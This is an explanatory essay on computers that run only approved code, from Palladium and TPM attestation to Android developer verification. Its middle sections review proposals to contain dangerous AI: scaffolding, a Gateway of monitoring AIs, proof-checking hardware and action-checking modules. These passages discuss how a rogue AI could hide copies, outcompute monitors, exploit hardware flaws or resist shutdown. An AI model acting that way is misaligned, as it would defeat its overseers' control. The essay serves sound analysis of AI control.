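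Microsoft answered that Palladium had no features that would make it easier for a program to detect or delete files. Schoen had met the Palladium team and heard Green present his argument, and he concluded that both sides were right. Palladium did not include the list, but a software company could build one on top of it, and Schoen worked out a protocol for this. He also thought it reasonable to expect large customers to ask for one. So Green had shown that revocation was possible, but his claim that it would happen was a prediction about what software companies would choose to do.

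Hinde noticed that Microsoft treated such choices inconsistently. When critics raised copy protection or censorship, the company said that Palladium was only a neutral base and that application developers would be responsible for what they built on it. But it said Palladium itself would keep people's credit card numbers safe at home, although that also depended on applications that developers had not yet written.

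The critics doubted the security benefits too. Anderson and the security writer Jon Lasser pointed out that the most common viruses of the time no longer altered executables. They were scripts inside documents and emails, which Word or Outlook ran. Word itself would have been unchanged, so it would have passed every check while running the virus.

### Schoen's owner override

Schoen wanted to keep the hardware. He approved of three of its four features and thought the fourth, attestation, needed one change. Attestation reveals that a computer's software has been altered, which protects the owner if an intruder altered it but works against her if she altered it herself. The chip cannot distinguish between these cases, so the Alliance's design could treat the owner as an attacker.

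He proposed a remedy called owner override, which would let an owner who is physically at the computer make it issue any attestation she chose, accurate or not. A virus could not do this, because it cannot be physically present. Ana's bank would still find out if an intruder changed her browser, but if she changed it herself, she could have her computer report the browser the bank expected, so the bank could not hold the change against her. A company that owned its employees' laptops would control the override, so it could still check the laptops.

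With the override, nobody can use attestation to hold an owner to an agreement. A film studio could not be sure that a customer's player would delete a rented film, and players of an online game could not be sure that their opponents weren't cheating. Schoen accepted this because he thought third parties should not have that power over someone else's computer. The Trusted Computing Group saw reliable reports as the purpose of the chip and did not adopt the override. Anyone who wants to limit what owners themselves can run would have to reject it for the same reason.

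The Group was more flexible about privacy. William Arbaugh, a computer scientist, objected that nothing stopped the intermediary that vouched for each chip from misusing what it learned. A European Union agency raised similar concerns in January 2004. The Group proved willing to amend its specification, at least when the critic had the power to regulate it, as Hinde remarks. Later versions of the chip can prove that they are genuine without identifying themselves to anyone.

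### Walker's licence to publish

In *The Digital Imprimatur*, John Walker (2003) imagined what would happen if every such technology were in use at once. Walker had co-founded the software company Autodesk and spent years writing a free program for private internet calls. An imprimatur was an official licence to print a book, and he feared that computers would require a similar licence for every file.

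Walker predicted that each person, computer, program and document would have a certificate. A computer would not run a program that did not match its certificate, and it would check online from time to time whether the certificate had been revoked. Revoking it would "un-publish" the program, which would survive only on machines that already had it and never connected to the internet again. The computer would also refuse to start an operating system without a certificate. Walker thought the rules would apply to programs first, because malicious programs are dangerous, and then spread to documents, since a program is only one kind of file.

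Walker wrote much of the essay in the voice of people promoting the scheme, to show how reasonable each step would sound. Revocation, for example, would have the benefit of letting a company disable a program with a dangerous flaw before criminals could exploit it, but the same mechanism would also allow censorship.

Walker replied to the objection that users would revolt by saying that they had already accepted something similar. Most home broadband customers connected through a router that blocked incoming connections, and hardly anyone noticed that they could no longer run a website from home, as early internet users had done. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Walker drew, because the router took away something few people used, whereas a ban on uncertified programs would have stopped software that people used every day.

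The scenario he described also went well beyond the Alliance's specification, which did not require a computer to refuse anything. The scenario depended on further decisions by Microsoft, internet providers and governments. He expected the effort to restore central control over the internet to come within five to ten years.

### Two proposals in 2010

Seven years later, on 13 September 2010, Intel's head, Paul Otellini, proposed that PCs should allow only trusted software. In his *Intel Developer Forum Opening Keynote* (2010), he said he wanted to move from the "known bad" model of antivirus software to a "known good" model, in effect an allowlist. He said this was the fundamental reason Intel was buying McAfee, an antivirus company, for $7.7 billion.

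Otellini spent only a few sentences on the idea and named no product, approver or date, so reporters interpreted it differently. AnandTech (2010), in *IDF 2010*, hoped for something like a TPM for data centres. Jon Stokes (2010), in *Intel's walled garden plan to put A/V vendors out of business*, compared the plan to Apple's App Store. He expected Intel to supply other companies with the parts for their own closed systems and perhaps to run one itself, with McAfee approving the programs. For desktop computers, Stokes preferred several independent signing authorities, so that developers could apply to any of them, as websites do for certificates. He said he would happily use such a system on all his PCs.

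Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the plan "a very bad idea" in *Intel's "Known-Good" Plan* (2010) and referred readers to his essay *A New Threat to Generativity*. Generativity is the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's word for a technology's capacity to produce things its makers never anticipated, because anyone can contribute to it without permission. The PC is a standard example, since people unconnected with its manufacturers wrote most of the programs that made it useful.

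Zittrain also took the security problem seriously. In Boston Review's *protecting internet without wrecking it*, he asked how to keep the benefits of generativity while dealing with its vulnerabilities, since a machine that accepts unexpected contributions will also accept malicious ones. Stokes's independent authorities would reduce the power of any single approver, but Ana would still need approval from one of them.

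Other specialists doubted that the plan would get that far. In the mailing-list discussion *Intel plans crypto-walled-garden for x86* (2010), where Bellovin also posted his essay, Bill Frantz (2010) objected that nobody knew how to tell whether a program was good, and doubted that Intel would compensate customers when a "known good" program turned out to be bad. Ian Farquhar (2010), of the security company RSA, said that nobody would tolerate a closed system run by Intel. Peter Gutmann (2010), of the University of Auckland, predicted that the plan, like similar attempts before it, would come to nothing after five to ten years and several hundred million dollars.

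Gutmann was right about the outcome. Intel never released a general-purpose PC restricted to known-good programs, and McAfee went on selling products that scanned for threats. In 2017 Intel sold a majority stake in McAfee at a valuation of $4.2 billion.

In October 2010 Scott Charney, a Microsoft vice president who had led the US Justice Department's computer crime section, suggested attaching conditions to internet access. Infected computers can send spam and attack other people's machines, so he compared them to people with contagious diseases. Under his proposal, a computer would send its internet provider a "health certificate", and the provider could restrict the connection if the certificate was missing or invalid.

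John Gilmore (2010), in *Gilmore on the "computer health certificate" plan*, saw this as the old attestation scheme with a harsher penalty, because people who refused to attest would now have no internet connection, where before they would only have been unable to buy a song. Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, expected Intel and Microsoft to issue the certificates and to exclude Linux and home-built computers. He suggested that Linux should erase the manufacturer's attestation keys from every machine it ran on, so that too many computers would be physically unable to attest for any provider to demand it.

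Charney's own paper, *Collective Defense*, proposed less than that. The certificate would have shown that a computer had current updates, a working firewall, up-to-date antivirus software and no known infection. It would not have required approval for each program. Gilmore worried about what the certificate might cover later, once providers could demand one, and Charney's four conditions could not settle that.

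Gilmore compared software approval to getting a building permit in San Francisco, with its fees, delays and arbitrary inspectors. One reader replied that building rules exist to protect other people and that anyone can still build a house. Another thought software was different, because rules that programmers could easily prove they had followed wouldn't make anyone safer, and nobody could prove they had followed a rule that guaranteed safety. A third answered that building rules don't guarantee safety either. They make fires and collapses less likely, he said, and firewalls and limits on failed logins reduce risk in the same way. The third reply seems right about Charney's list, since a provider could check for a firewall without predicting what any program would do.

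Within a few months, Charney gave up on enforcement by internet providers. In February 2011 he proposed instead that a website, such as a bank's, could ask customers for a health certificate for their computer, and that customers could decline and accept the consequences.

### Why the chip spread and compulsory approval did not

The chip could go into a PC without changing anything for its owner, because existing programs still ran and anyone who disliked the chip could leave it switched off. Mandatory approval would have caused trouble from the first day, because people already owned thousands of programs that no approver had signed. Some of the programs' makers had gone out of business, and many companies depended on software they had written for themselves.

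Palladium ran into this difficulty even though it would have let every old program run. Its protections worked only for programs written for the nexus, and in 2004 Microsoft announced a redesign because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their existing programs. The secure keyboard and display connections had also proved costly and awkward to use. In 2005, with Windows Vista running late, Microsoft cut most of what remained. It kept BitLocker, which used the chip to give owners something they wanted, protection for their files if someone stole their laptop.

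Microsoft could also influence nearly every PC maker at once through its Windows certification rules. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer writing as mjg59 (2012), explained that the rules for Windows 8 required manufacturers to ship Secure Boot. Such a requirement works well for a component that costs little and blocks few of the programs people use. Microsoft also required manufacturers to let owners of ordinary PCs turn Secure Boot off, which removed much of the reason to resist it.

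Microsoft did require signatures where there was little old software to protect. The 64-bit version of Windows Vista would not load unsigned drivers, but hardware companies had to write new drivers for 64-bit Windows anyway, so signing them added little work. Phones and game consoles also started without existing programs to protect.

It is harder to say how much the protests contributed. They certainly damaged the names Palladium and Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, although a Microsoft manager denied that the company dropped the Palladium name because of criticism. Microsoft's stated reasons for cutting the design were rewriting, cost and delay, which would have applied even if nobody had objected. But a company facing such criticism had little reason to spend more on features its customers weren't asking for.

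Copyright owners, meanwhile, found they could manage with less protection. Record companies began selling songs without copy protection in 2007, and by 2009 Apple's store had dropped it from all music. Film studios kept copy protection but settled for a protected route from the media player to the screen, which didn't require anyone to approve the other programs on the computer.

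## How has the idea been proposed as a safeguard against dangerous AI?

The companies behind Palladium wanted to protect films and documents and guard against viruses. The people who later proposed restricting computers as a defence against AI were mostly researchers and forum writers who did not sell hardware. They disagree about which checks a program should pass before a computer runs it. Some would accept signatures from approved parties, while others want a mathematical proof of what the program will do.

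### Whether better security is worth the cost

In 2009 commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, discussed whether better computer security could stop a dangerous AI from spreading. One pointed out that people already had experience with worms, programs that spread across networks beyond their authors' control. The usual defences are to isolate networks, run different software on different machines, limit how fast machines can make connections, and watch for unusual traffic. The commenter asked whether these defences might be a cheap way to reduce the risk a lot.

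Wei Dai, the cryptographer who wrote Crypto++, thought such safeguards were an expensive way to reduce the danger a little. Companies and governments already had strong reasons to protect their networks and spent billions of dollars doing so, yet intruders, some of them amateurs, kept getting in. Hundreds of millions of other computers had no real protection because their owners didn't know how to provide it. In a later post, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai recalled once thinking that security work was the best way to make advanced AI turn out well.

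Another commenter asked about object capabilities, a design in which a program can reach only the files and connections that someone gives it. Ana's photo program might receive only her picture folder, so it couldn't send the pictures to a stranger. Dai thought this sounded like a good idea and didn't know why so few systems used it. But he doubted that any security measure could reduce the risk substantially without a huge cost, and he suggested that a well-funded group work out the cost.

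A third commenter doubted that security would help, however much was spent on it, and argued that an AI could earn money online and rent more computers. The commenter also said that safeguards restrict what an AI does without changing its goals, so it would return to pursuing them once nobody could check it, even after a thousand years of cooperation.

Dai's evidence came from machines that run unknown programs by default, so it applies less to machines that refuse them. It does show that organisations are slow to change their computers even when intruders are costing them money. The third commenter makes a strong argument against security as a permanent solution, but a measure that delayed a dangerous AI for ten years could still be worth having.

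### Omohundro's scaffolding

In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI pursuing almost any goal rationally would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and make copies of itself. In his example, a robot built only to win chess games has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win while it is off. He thought existing computers would be vulnerable to systems with these tendencies, so he wanted to rebuild the computing infrastructure.

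He saw three chances to stop a harmful system: before anyone creates it, soon after someone deploys it, and after it has gained significant resources. He compared the last to fighting a forest fire that has already spread. Early action matters even more because safe systems have to respect limits that harmful ones ignore, so they need more resources to match them.

Omohundro proposed starting with very restricted AI systems. The builders would prove that each one runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions, and improves itself only in ways that preserve these limits. They would then use these systems to design less restricted successors and prove that those were safe too. He called this scaffolding, after the wooden frame that holds up a stone arch until the arch can stand by itself.

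The infrastructure would also have to catch systems built by people who ignored the plan. Omohundro (2013) wrote in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* that it should detect dangerous systems, preferably before anyone deploys them, and that this suggested a need for pervasive surveillance. He hoped that future surveillance systems could look for precisely defined kinds of dangerous behaviour and provably keep everything else private. The slides for the talk *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014) list "trusted computation" and "constrained AIs" among the parts of a trusted infrastructure, along with trusted money, voting and manufacturing.

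This is a research programme, and it leaves open who would run the infrastructure. Omohundro also identified a weakness that later critics emphasized. A proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, and an AI that wanted to escape its limits would look for places where the model differs from the real machine. Researchers had recently shown that one virtual machine could extract a secret key from another on the same computer, although the two were supposed to be separate. The key leaked through a part of the processor that they shared.

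### A gateway that counts signatures

Two LessWrong essays describe something closer to a computer that runs only approved code, except that most of the approvers are AIs. *Environments for killing AIs* (2013), which was posted in March 2018 but treats 2013 as the present, imagines several AIs that have agreed to improve themselves slowly. If one breaks the agreement, the others have to stop it. The essay argues that they would probably fail on the internet as it was, because copies of the rogue AI could survive in file-sharing archives, on hacked computers, or on a disk that someone had agreed to store without knowing what was on it. Copies could survive even if governments made everyone wipe their computers at the same time, because some hospitals would stay on their own power supplies and some gamers would reload their saved games.

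The essay proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that every AI would count as rogue unless it kept itself in a condition that the others could monitor. This applies the principle of an allowlist to AIs. The monitoring wouldn't have to cover every phone and laptop because, by the essay's estimate, most of the useful computing power is in about a million local networks large enough to have servers and technical staff.

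The sequel, *Trustworthy Computing* (April 2018), describes how a program would get permission to run. Suppose the group has 20 members and a new AI seeks to join. The group first writes a program called a Monitor, which has a fixed amount of computing time and an end date, to watch the newcomer. All 21 AIs can read the Monitor's code. Once they are satisfied with it, each one sends a program called the Gateway a signed message with the Monitor's hash and permitted computing time. The Gateway then starts the Monitor. The newcomer submits a version of itself that the Monitor can understand, and the Gateway starts that version once the Monitor approves it.

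The Gateway can be simple because it only applies rules that the members have agreed, and the members do the judging. But it controls only some of the world's computers, and the essay considers what could happen on the rest. Suppose one of 20 equal members finds a way to use computing power a thousand times more efficiently, and the other 19 lend 90% of their resources to stop it:

19 × 0.9 = 17.1 members' worth of computing

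The rogue can match that with less than 2% of what one member normally has (17.1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0171), so it needs only a small supply of computers outside the Gateway's control.

To catch such a rogue, the group of AIs would let a program called the Sheriff improve itself faster than any of them could follow. According to the essay, the hardest part is creating a Sheriff that would reliably stop afterwards, since it might persuade people to give it everything. A reader of the first essay asked why an AI with so many hiding places wouldn't find its way back online. The design can't reliably prevent this while many computers remain outside it. It also depends on powerful AIs keeping their agreements, which is much of what a safeguard is supposed to ensure.

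### Proof-carrying code

A signature on Ana's program shows that someone approved it, but a program can also carry evidence about how it behaves. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof, checkable by machine, that it obeys a stated rule. Necula and his adviser Peter Lee first tried it on small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system's kernel, where a stray memory access can crash the machine.

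Suppose Ana's photo program contains a list of the 12 month names, in positions 0 to 11. The machine's rule is that a program may read only inside its own lists. Her program takes the month number, m, from a photograph, which might be damaged and contain any number at all. It then follows two instructions:

1. If m is less than 1 or greater than 12, stop.
2. Read the name at position m − 1.

The machine works through these instructions and derives what has to be true for the program to obey the rule:

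if 1 ≤ m ≤ 12, then 0 ≤ m − 1 ≤ 11

Ana's proof has one step, subtracting 1 from each part of 1 ≤ m ≤ 12. The checker confirms that subtraction is permitted and that the result matches, and the machine then runs the program.

Now an intruder changes the second instruction so that it reads position m. The machine derives a new condition from the altered code:

if 1 ≤ m ≤ 12, then 0 ≤ m ≤ 11

This is false when m is 12, so no proof of it exists and the machine rejects the program. Ana didn't need a secret key, so nobody could have stolen one. The machine could accept a program from a stranger, or from an AI that nobody trusts, as long as the proof was valid.

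But the intruder could also leave the two instructions alone and add others that copy the pictures to a stranger. If the added instructions obeyed the rule about lists, the intruder could write a valid proof for the whole program, and the machine would run it. To stop this, somebody would have to write a rule about where pictures may go.

### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed using proof-carrying code to control AI as well as to prevent memory errors. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro want powerful chips to be physically unable to run a program unless it carries a proof that it meets a safety standard, with stricter standards where the risk is greater. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but humans would keep control of the standards and the program that checks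 the proofs.

They compare this with drug approval. A drug company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a product, and an AI developer would similarly have to meet standards that society had agreed on. The law would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check, so enforcement would be automatic.

In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, a terrorist group wants AI to help it make and release a deadly virus. The chips in the data centre would not run an AI program that nobody had certified as safe, and the group would face further checks at the machines that synthesise DNA and in the drones meant to spread the virus. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

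The proposals so far differ in what they ask of a program and in whom they trust to judge it:

| Proposal | What must a program show before it runs? | Who decides? | Which danger is it meant to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm defences and object capabilities (2009) | Nothing, though it may face limits once it is running | The owner of each computer or network | An AI that spreads from machine to machine |
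| Scaffolding (2013) | For the early AI systems, a proof that they stay within set hardware and resources | Left open | AI that gathers resources and resists shutdown |
| The Gateway (2018) | Signatures on its hash from every member | The member AIs, with some human say | An AI that secretly improves itself faster than agreed |
| Proof-checking hardware (2023) | A proof that it meets a safety standard | Society, through industry standards and law | AI that acts against people, and people who misuse AI |

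Today's leading AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro think such networks are too messy to verify easily. They expect people to use neural networks to discover useful methods, then have AI tools rewrite those methods as ordinary code whose properties can be proved. They argue that this code need not be slower, because the advantage of neural networks is in how they learn, and other kinds of program can run just as efficiently once the learning is done.

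Training is harder to fit into the scheme, because a developer has to run a neural network an enormous number of times while training it, before anyone could prove anything about the result. Chips that enforced the rule strictly would make training impossible, but an exception for training would allow the most capable unproven systems to run, which is what the rule exists to prevent. The developer might instead prove that nothing harmful can leave the training computers, but that would be hard because the proof would have to cover a building full of equipment and the people who work there.

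### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A program doesn't have to be very capable to check a formal proof written by a very capable AI, because the proof spells out every step. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs. It is only 300 lines long, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

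The author of a proof has to find the steps, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, with two options at each one:

possible proofs: 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

steps to check once someone has found the right one: 40

If the author can guess a useful intermediate result halfway through, the search splits into two searches of 20 steps:

2²⁰ + 2²⁰ ≈ 2.1 million

That is about half a million times less work. Experienced programmers already break problems up this way, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at it too.

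A short proof checker also partly solves the problem of Thompson's compiler. Omohundro argued that people could write one by hand for any particular machine and inspect it directly, without relying on complicated tools made by others. They could then use it to check proofs about everything else. They would still have to trust the hardware it ran on.

Finding the proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that its code does what its specification requires. When its developers published the proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took them around 20 person-years.

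### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way.

The reasoning builds on Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. Suppose someone had a perfect tester for whether a program ever erases the disk. For any program P, they could write a second program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then erases the disk. The second program erases the disk only if P finishes. The tester could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

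This rules out a perfect approver, one that would accept every safe program and refuse every unsafe one, but not an approver that sometimes refuses safe programs. A machine that requires a proof is an approver of this kind. It checks whether a program comes with a valid proof instead of analyzing whether an unknown program is safe, so it refuses many harmless programs whose authors couldn't find a proof.

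Omohundro made a related point in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical LessWrong post. He wrote that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design software with verification in mind. Ana's program was easy to prove safe because it tested m before using it. A more tangled version might have worked just as well but been much harder to prove anything about.

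Rice's theorem doesn't show that complex AI will always have unintended consequences, because proving something about one program is a different task from deciding it for all programs. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the same mathematics that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will avoid unsafe actions, and many popular summaries took this to mean that unintended consequences are inevitable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that such a result would have huge implications for formal verification, the established field that uses mathematical proof to check hardware and software.

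Tegmark and Omohundro overstate what a missing proof shows. They argue that a computer has only a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is right in principle, because someone could check every state. But a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A true statement may have no proof short enough for anyone to write down, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence that a program is dangerous.

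### Can anyone prove that a program is harmless?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that proofs work on systems with fully specified rules and that the real world is much messier. Omohundro replied at length in the comments, and the two disagreed about how to define harm, how to model the physical world, and whether AI would make the effort practical in time.

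A machine can't check a program against the rule "do no harm" until someone writes the rule mathematically. Dickson's example was a DNA synthesis machine that must never produce anything dangerous. To know whether a new virus would harm people, he argued, someone would have to simulate the virus in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

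One of Dickson's critics correctly objected that nobody needs such a simulation to stop a machine from making particular known pathogens, and a proof of this narrower kind seems achievable. But a deny list of known pathogens has the same weakness as antivirus software, because it can't include a pathogen that an AI has just invented. Dickson was answering Tegmark and Omohundro's own claim that the AI designing the molecules would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

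Another commenter gave an example that doesn't involve biology. A programmer can prove that her program has no memory errors and always does what she intended. To prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests, she would need a description of every other system the program might contact, including faults that nobody has discovered. It is therefore much harder to prove that a program poses no threat to the rest of the world, as a safeguard against dangerous AI requires, than to prove that it can withstand attacks from the rest of the world.

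In his best reply, Omohundro narrowed the goal, saying he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. If the hardware were provably protected, people could put hard limits on how much computing power an AI gets and whether it can copy itself. Engineers can state these rules precisely because they concern chips, keys and memory, and this part of the proposal survives Dickson's objection. But the narrower goal no longer includes proving that an AI is harmless, so someone would still have to judge which programs should get the computing power.

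Dickson's example for the physical world was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the descent itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%.

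Omohundro answered that physicists already have laws that cover everything in ordinary life. A commenter pointed out that nobody could work out from those laws alone how water freezes under pressure, and that physicists use experiments to guide different approximations for each kind of problem. Dickson's argument is stronger here because complete laws don't give us a usable model of a virus or a crowd.

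Omohundro's comparison with bridges is stronger. The world's roughly five million bridges rarely fall down, because engineers follow precise rules about loads and materials. A proof could show that an AI's design for a bridge follows those rules, so a human wouldn't have to check it. But engineers trust the rules because they have tested them on real bridges for a very long time. Nobody has a comparable record of attacks by advanced AI, which, unlike wind, could search for weaknesses.

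Dickson also asked how a machine's owner could know that it matches the one described in the proof. A chip might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and inspectable chips among the problems still to solve, so whether violations are "provably" impossible also depends on factories and inspectors.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, argues more broadly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof based on a model of the world and a definition of safety only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. His objection seems right for a rule like "harmless to humans". But moving the problem helps when the rule is short enough for people to inspect, as Ana's was, because they can then check one line instead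 of a whole program.

### Proofs written by AI

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, and he thought this would make verified software cheap. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he expected it to give major help with models and definitions only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late.

The forecast about proofs has held up well. In 2025 Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, a language whose checker can verify every step. By early 2026 AI systems had also settled several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Lean had checked some of those proofs.

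Results on software are more relevant here. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues gave AI models formal specifications and asked them to write code and prove that it met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the models were given the code and only had to complete the proof, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These tasks are far smaller than an operating system, and the scores are a year old, but the improvement supports Omohundro's argument about cost.

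In all these tests somebody supplied the specification. Better proof-writing doesn't answer Dickson's main doubts, which were about writing specifications and modelling the world. It also doesn't turn a neural network into code. In 2024 Tegmark and colleagues published a method that did this automatically for small networks, and it succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks of the kind a programming student might solve. A large language model is vastly bigger, and much of what it has learned may have no short description. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI able to explain all its own knowledge as code might already be as capable as the systems they want to control.

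### Checking actions instead of programs

*Governable AI* (2025) instead proposes checking an AI's actions without verifying the AI itself. It assumes an AI with unlimited intelligence and extreme motives, and places a simple rule-checking module between that AI and the outside world. The module checks each proposed action against a set of rules, and a protected platform is supposed to prevent the AI from bypassing the module, altering it or forging its approval. Whoever governs the AI writes the rules, separately from the engineers who build the platform. The paper includes a prototype and a formal proof of these security properties.

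The proof depends on a defined list of threats and on standard assumptions about cryptography, chiefly that nobody can forge a signature in a practical amount of time. Those assumptions are reasonable, and cryptographers have tested them for decades. The platform is a bigger worry, because its chips and sensors have to behave as the proof describes. This raises Dickson's question about the machine in front of its owner again.

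The rules must also be right. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant, and the module forbids it to open a valve when the pressure is above a certain limit. Even if the module enforces that rule perfectly, the AI could still cause an accident through a sequence of permitted steps that nobody had thought to forbid. The arrangement also protects people only from an AI connected to such a platform. A copy of the same AI on an ordinary computer would be unrestricted unless that computer also blocked it from running.

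## Where do machines already refuse unapproved code?

More than a billion machines already refuse to run unapproved programs, and most of them are iPhones. Their makers added this restriction to stop piracy, malware and fraud, not to guard against AI. They still had to decide what to check, who would approve it, and what to do about owners who wanted to run something else. Owners have the least choice about what to run on game consoles and the most on ordinary Windows PCs.

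### Consoles and iPhones

In 1985 Nintendo began selling a console in the United States that kept resetting itself unless the game cartridge contained a matching chip. Today's consoles check a digital signature on every program instead. A studio makes a contract with the console's maker and submits its game for testing, and the maker signs the version that passes. Owners have no setting that turns the check off. Console makers often earn little on the hardware and take a share of each game sold, so they have a strong commercial reason to keep unapproved software out.

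Malware on consoles is almost unheard of, but the makers have had more trouble stopping owners from running unapproved software. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's read-only start-up code that let owners do this. Nintendo could not repair the code in the more than 15 million consoles it had already sold, though it put corrected chips in new ones later that year.

Sony once let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, which turned the console into a cheap general-purpose computer. A US Air Force laboratory built a supercomputer from about 1,700 of them. In April 2010 Sony removed the option through a software update, citing security. Owners who declined the update could no longer play online. Sony eventually paid $3.75 million to settle a class action.

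The iPhone is almost as strict. Its kernel runs only code with a valid signature that leads back to Apple, and the owner cannot change that. To offer her photo program in the App Store, Ana would pay $99 a year and submit every version for review by Apple's staff and automated tools. Apple says it reviewed about 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.9 million, roughly a quarter. It also rejects apps for crashing or breaking its business rules, so the figure is a poor measure of how much malware the reviewers caught.

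### Locked laptops with a way out

Some laptops come with Windows in S mode, which runs only parts of Windows and apps from Microsoft's store. The owner can leave S mode for free but can't return to it without reinstalling Windows.

When Microsoft launched the first version in 2017, it said that no known ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) could run on it. The news site ZDNet asked a security researcher, Matthew Hickey, to try to break into a laptop running it, and he took control in about three hours. He started from a macro, a small script inside a Word document. Palladium's critics had said that such checks would miss this kind of attack. Hickey didn't use known ransomware, so his attack didn't disprove Microsoft's claim.

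A Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's ChromeOS, keeps its system software on a read-only volume that Google has signed. ChromeOS won't directly run ordinary programs that the user has downloaded, and people do most things on it in the web browser. An owner can switch to developer mode, which turns off the system's signature checks. Switching erases the files stored on the laptop, so a thief can't use developer mode to read them. A warning then appears at every start-up so that later users know someone may have changed the system. Schools and companies can forbid developer mode on laptops they manage.

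Since 2018 many Chromebooks have also offered a separate Linux area for unapproved programs. It runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the laptop. Ana could test her drafts there without switching off any protection.

Google says it knows of no successful ransomware attack on a Chromebook, a laptop used by millions of schoolchildren. The signature check is not the only reason. Chromebook users keep most of their files on Google's servers, so there is less on the laptop for a criminal to encrypt, and criminals have many more Windows machines to attack.

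### Android starts asking who made the app

Android phones have always required a signature on every app, but developers could make their own keys anonymously. The phone used the signature mainly to check that an update came from whoever had signed the original app. Owners could also install an app directly from a developer's website, which is called sideloading, after dismissing some warnings.

In August 2025 Google announced that it would tie the signing keys to identifiable people. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared the plan to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search. Google would confirm the developer's identity without reviewing the app, to stop people whose malicious apps it had removed from returning at once under new names. From September 2026, every app installed on a certified phone in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore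 or Thailand would need a registered developer, and other countries would follow from 2027. The Indonesian and Thai governments and Brazil's banking federation welcomed the plan.

Google's *Android developer verification*, a post from November 2025, describes the fraud Google had in mind. A scammer phones a victim in Southeast Asia and says her bank account is in danger. He talks her through sideloading a "verification app" and ignoring the warnings. The app then reads the codes her bank sends her, and the scammer empties the account.

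Frey also reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware from internet-sideloaded sources than on Google Play, its own store. By March 2026, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times. Google didn't explain how it had counted or why the number had nearly doubled, and it has an interest in making its own store look safer. Sideloading probably is more dangerous, but these figures can't show how much of the danger comes from anonymous developers.

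A developer must give Google her name, address, email address and phone number and upload a copy of her ID, according to Techzine's *Google to require registration for Android developers, starting in September* (2026). If she distributes her apps only outside Google Play, she also pays $25. She then registers each app's identifier and shows that she controls its signing key.

The rule covers certified devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a repository of free and open-source apps, puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). Amazon's Fire tablets and some Huawei devices are exempt. Google delivers the check through Google Play services, which it updates itself, so the check also reaches phones that people bought years ago, including those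 running Android 7, released in 2016.

### Objections and concessions

F-Droid said that the rule would end the project as people knew it. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the project argued that it could not take over the identity of other people's apps or force volunteers to register with Google. It also pointed out that malicious apps had repeatedly turned up in Google Play, which had required developers to identify themselves since 2023.

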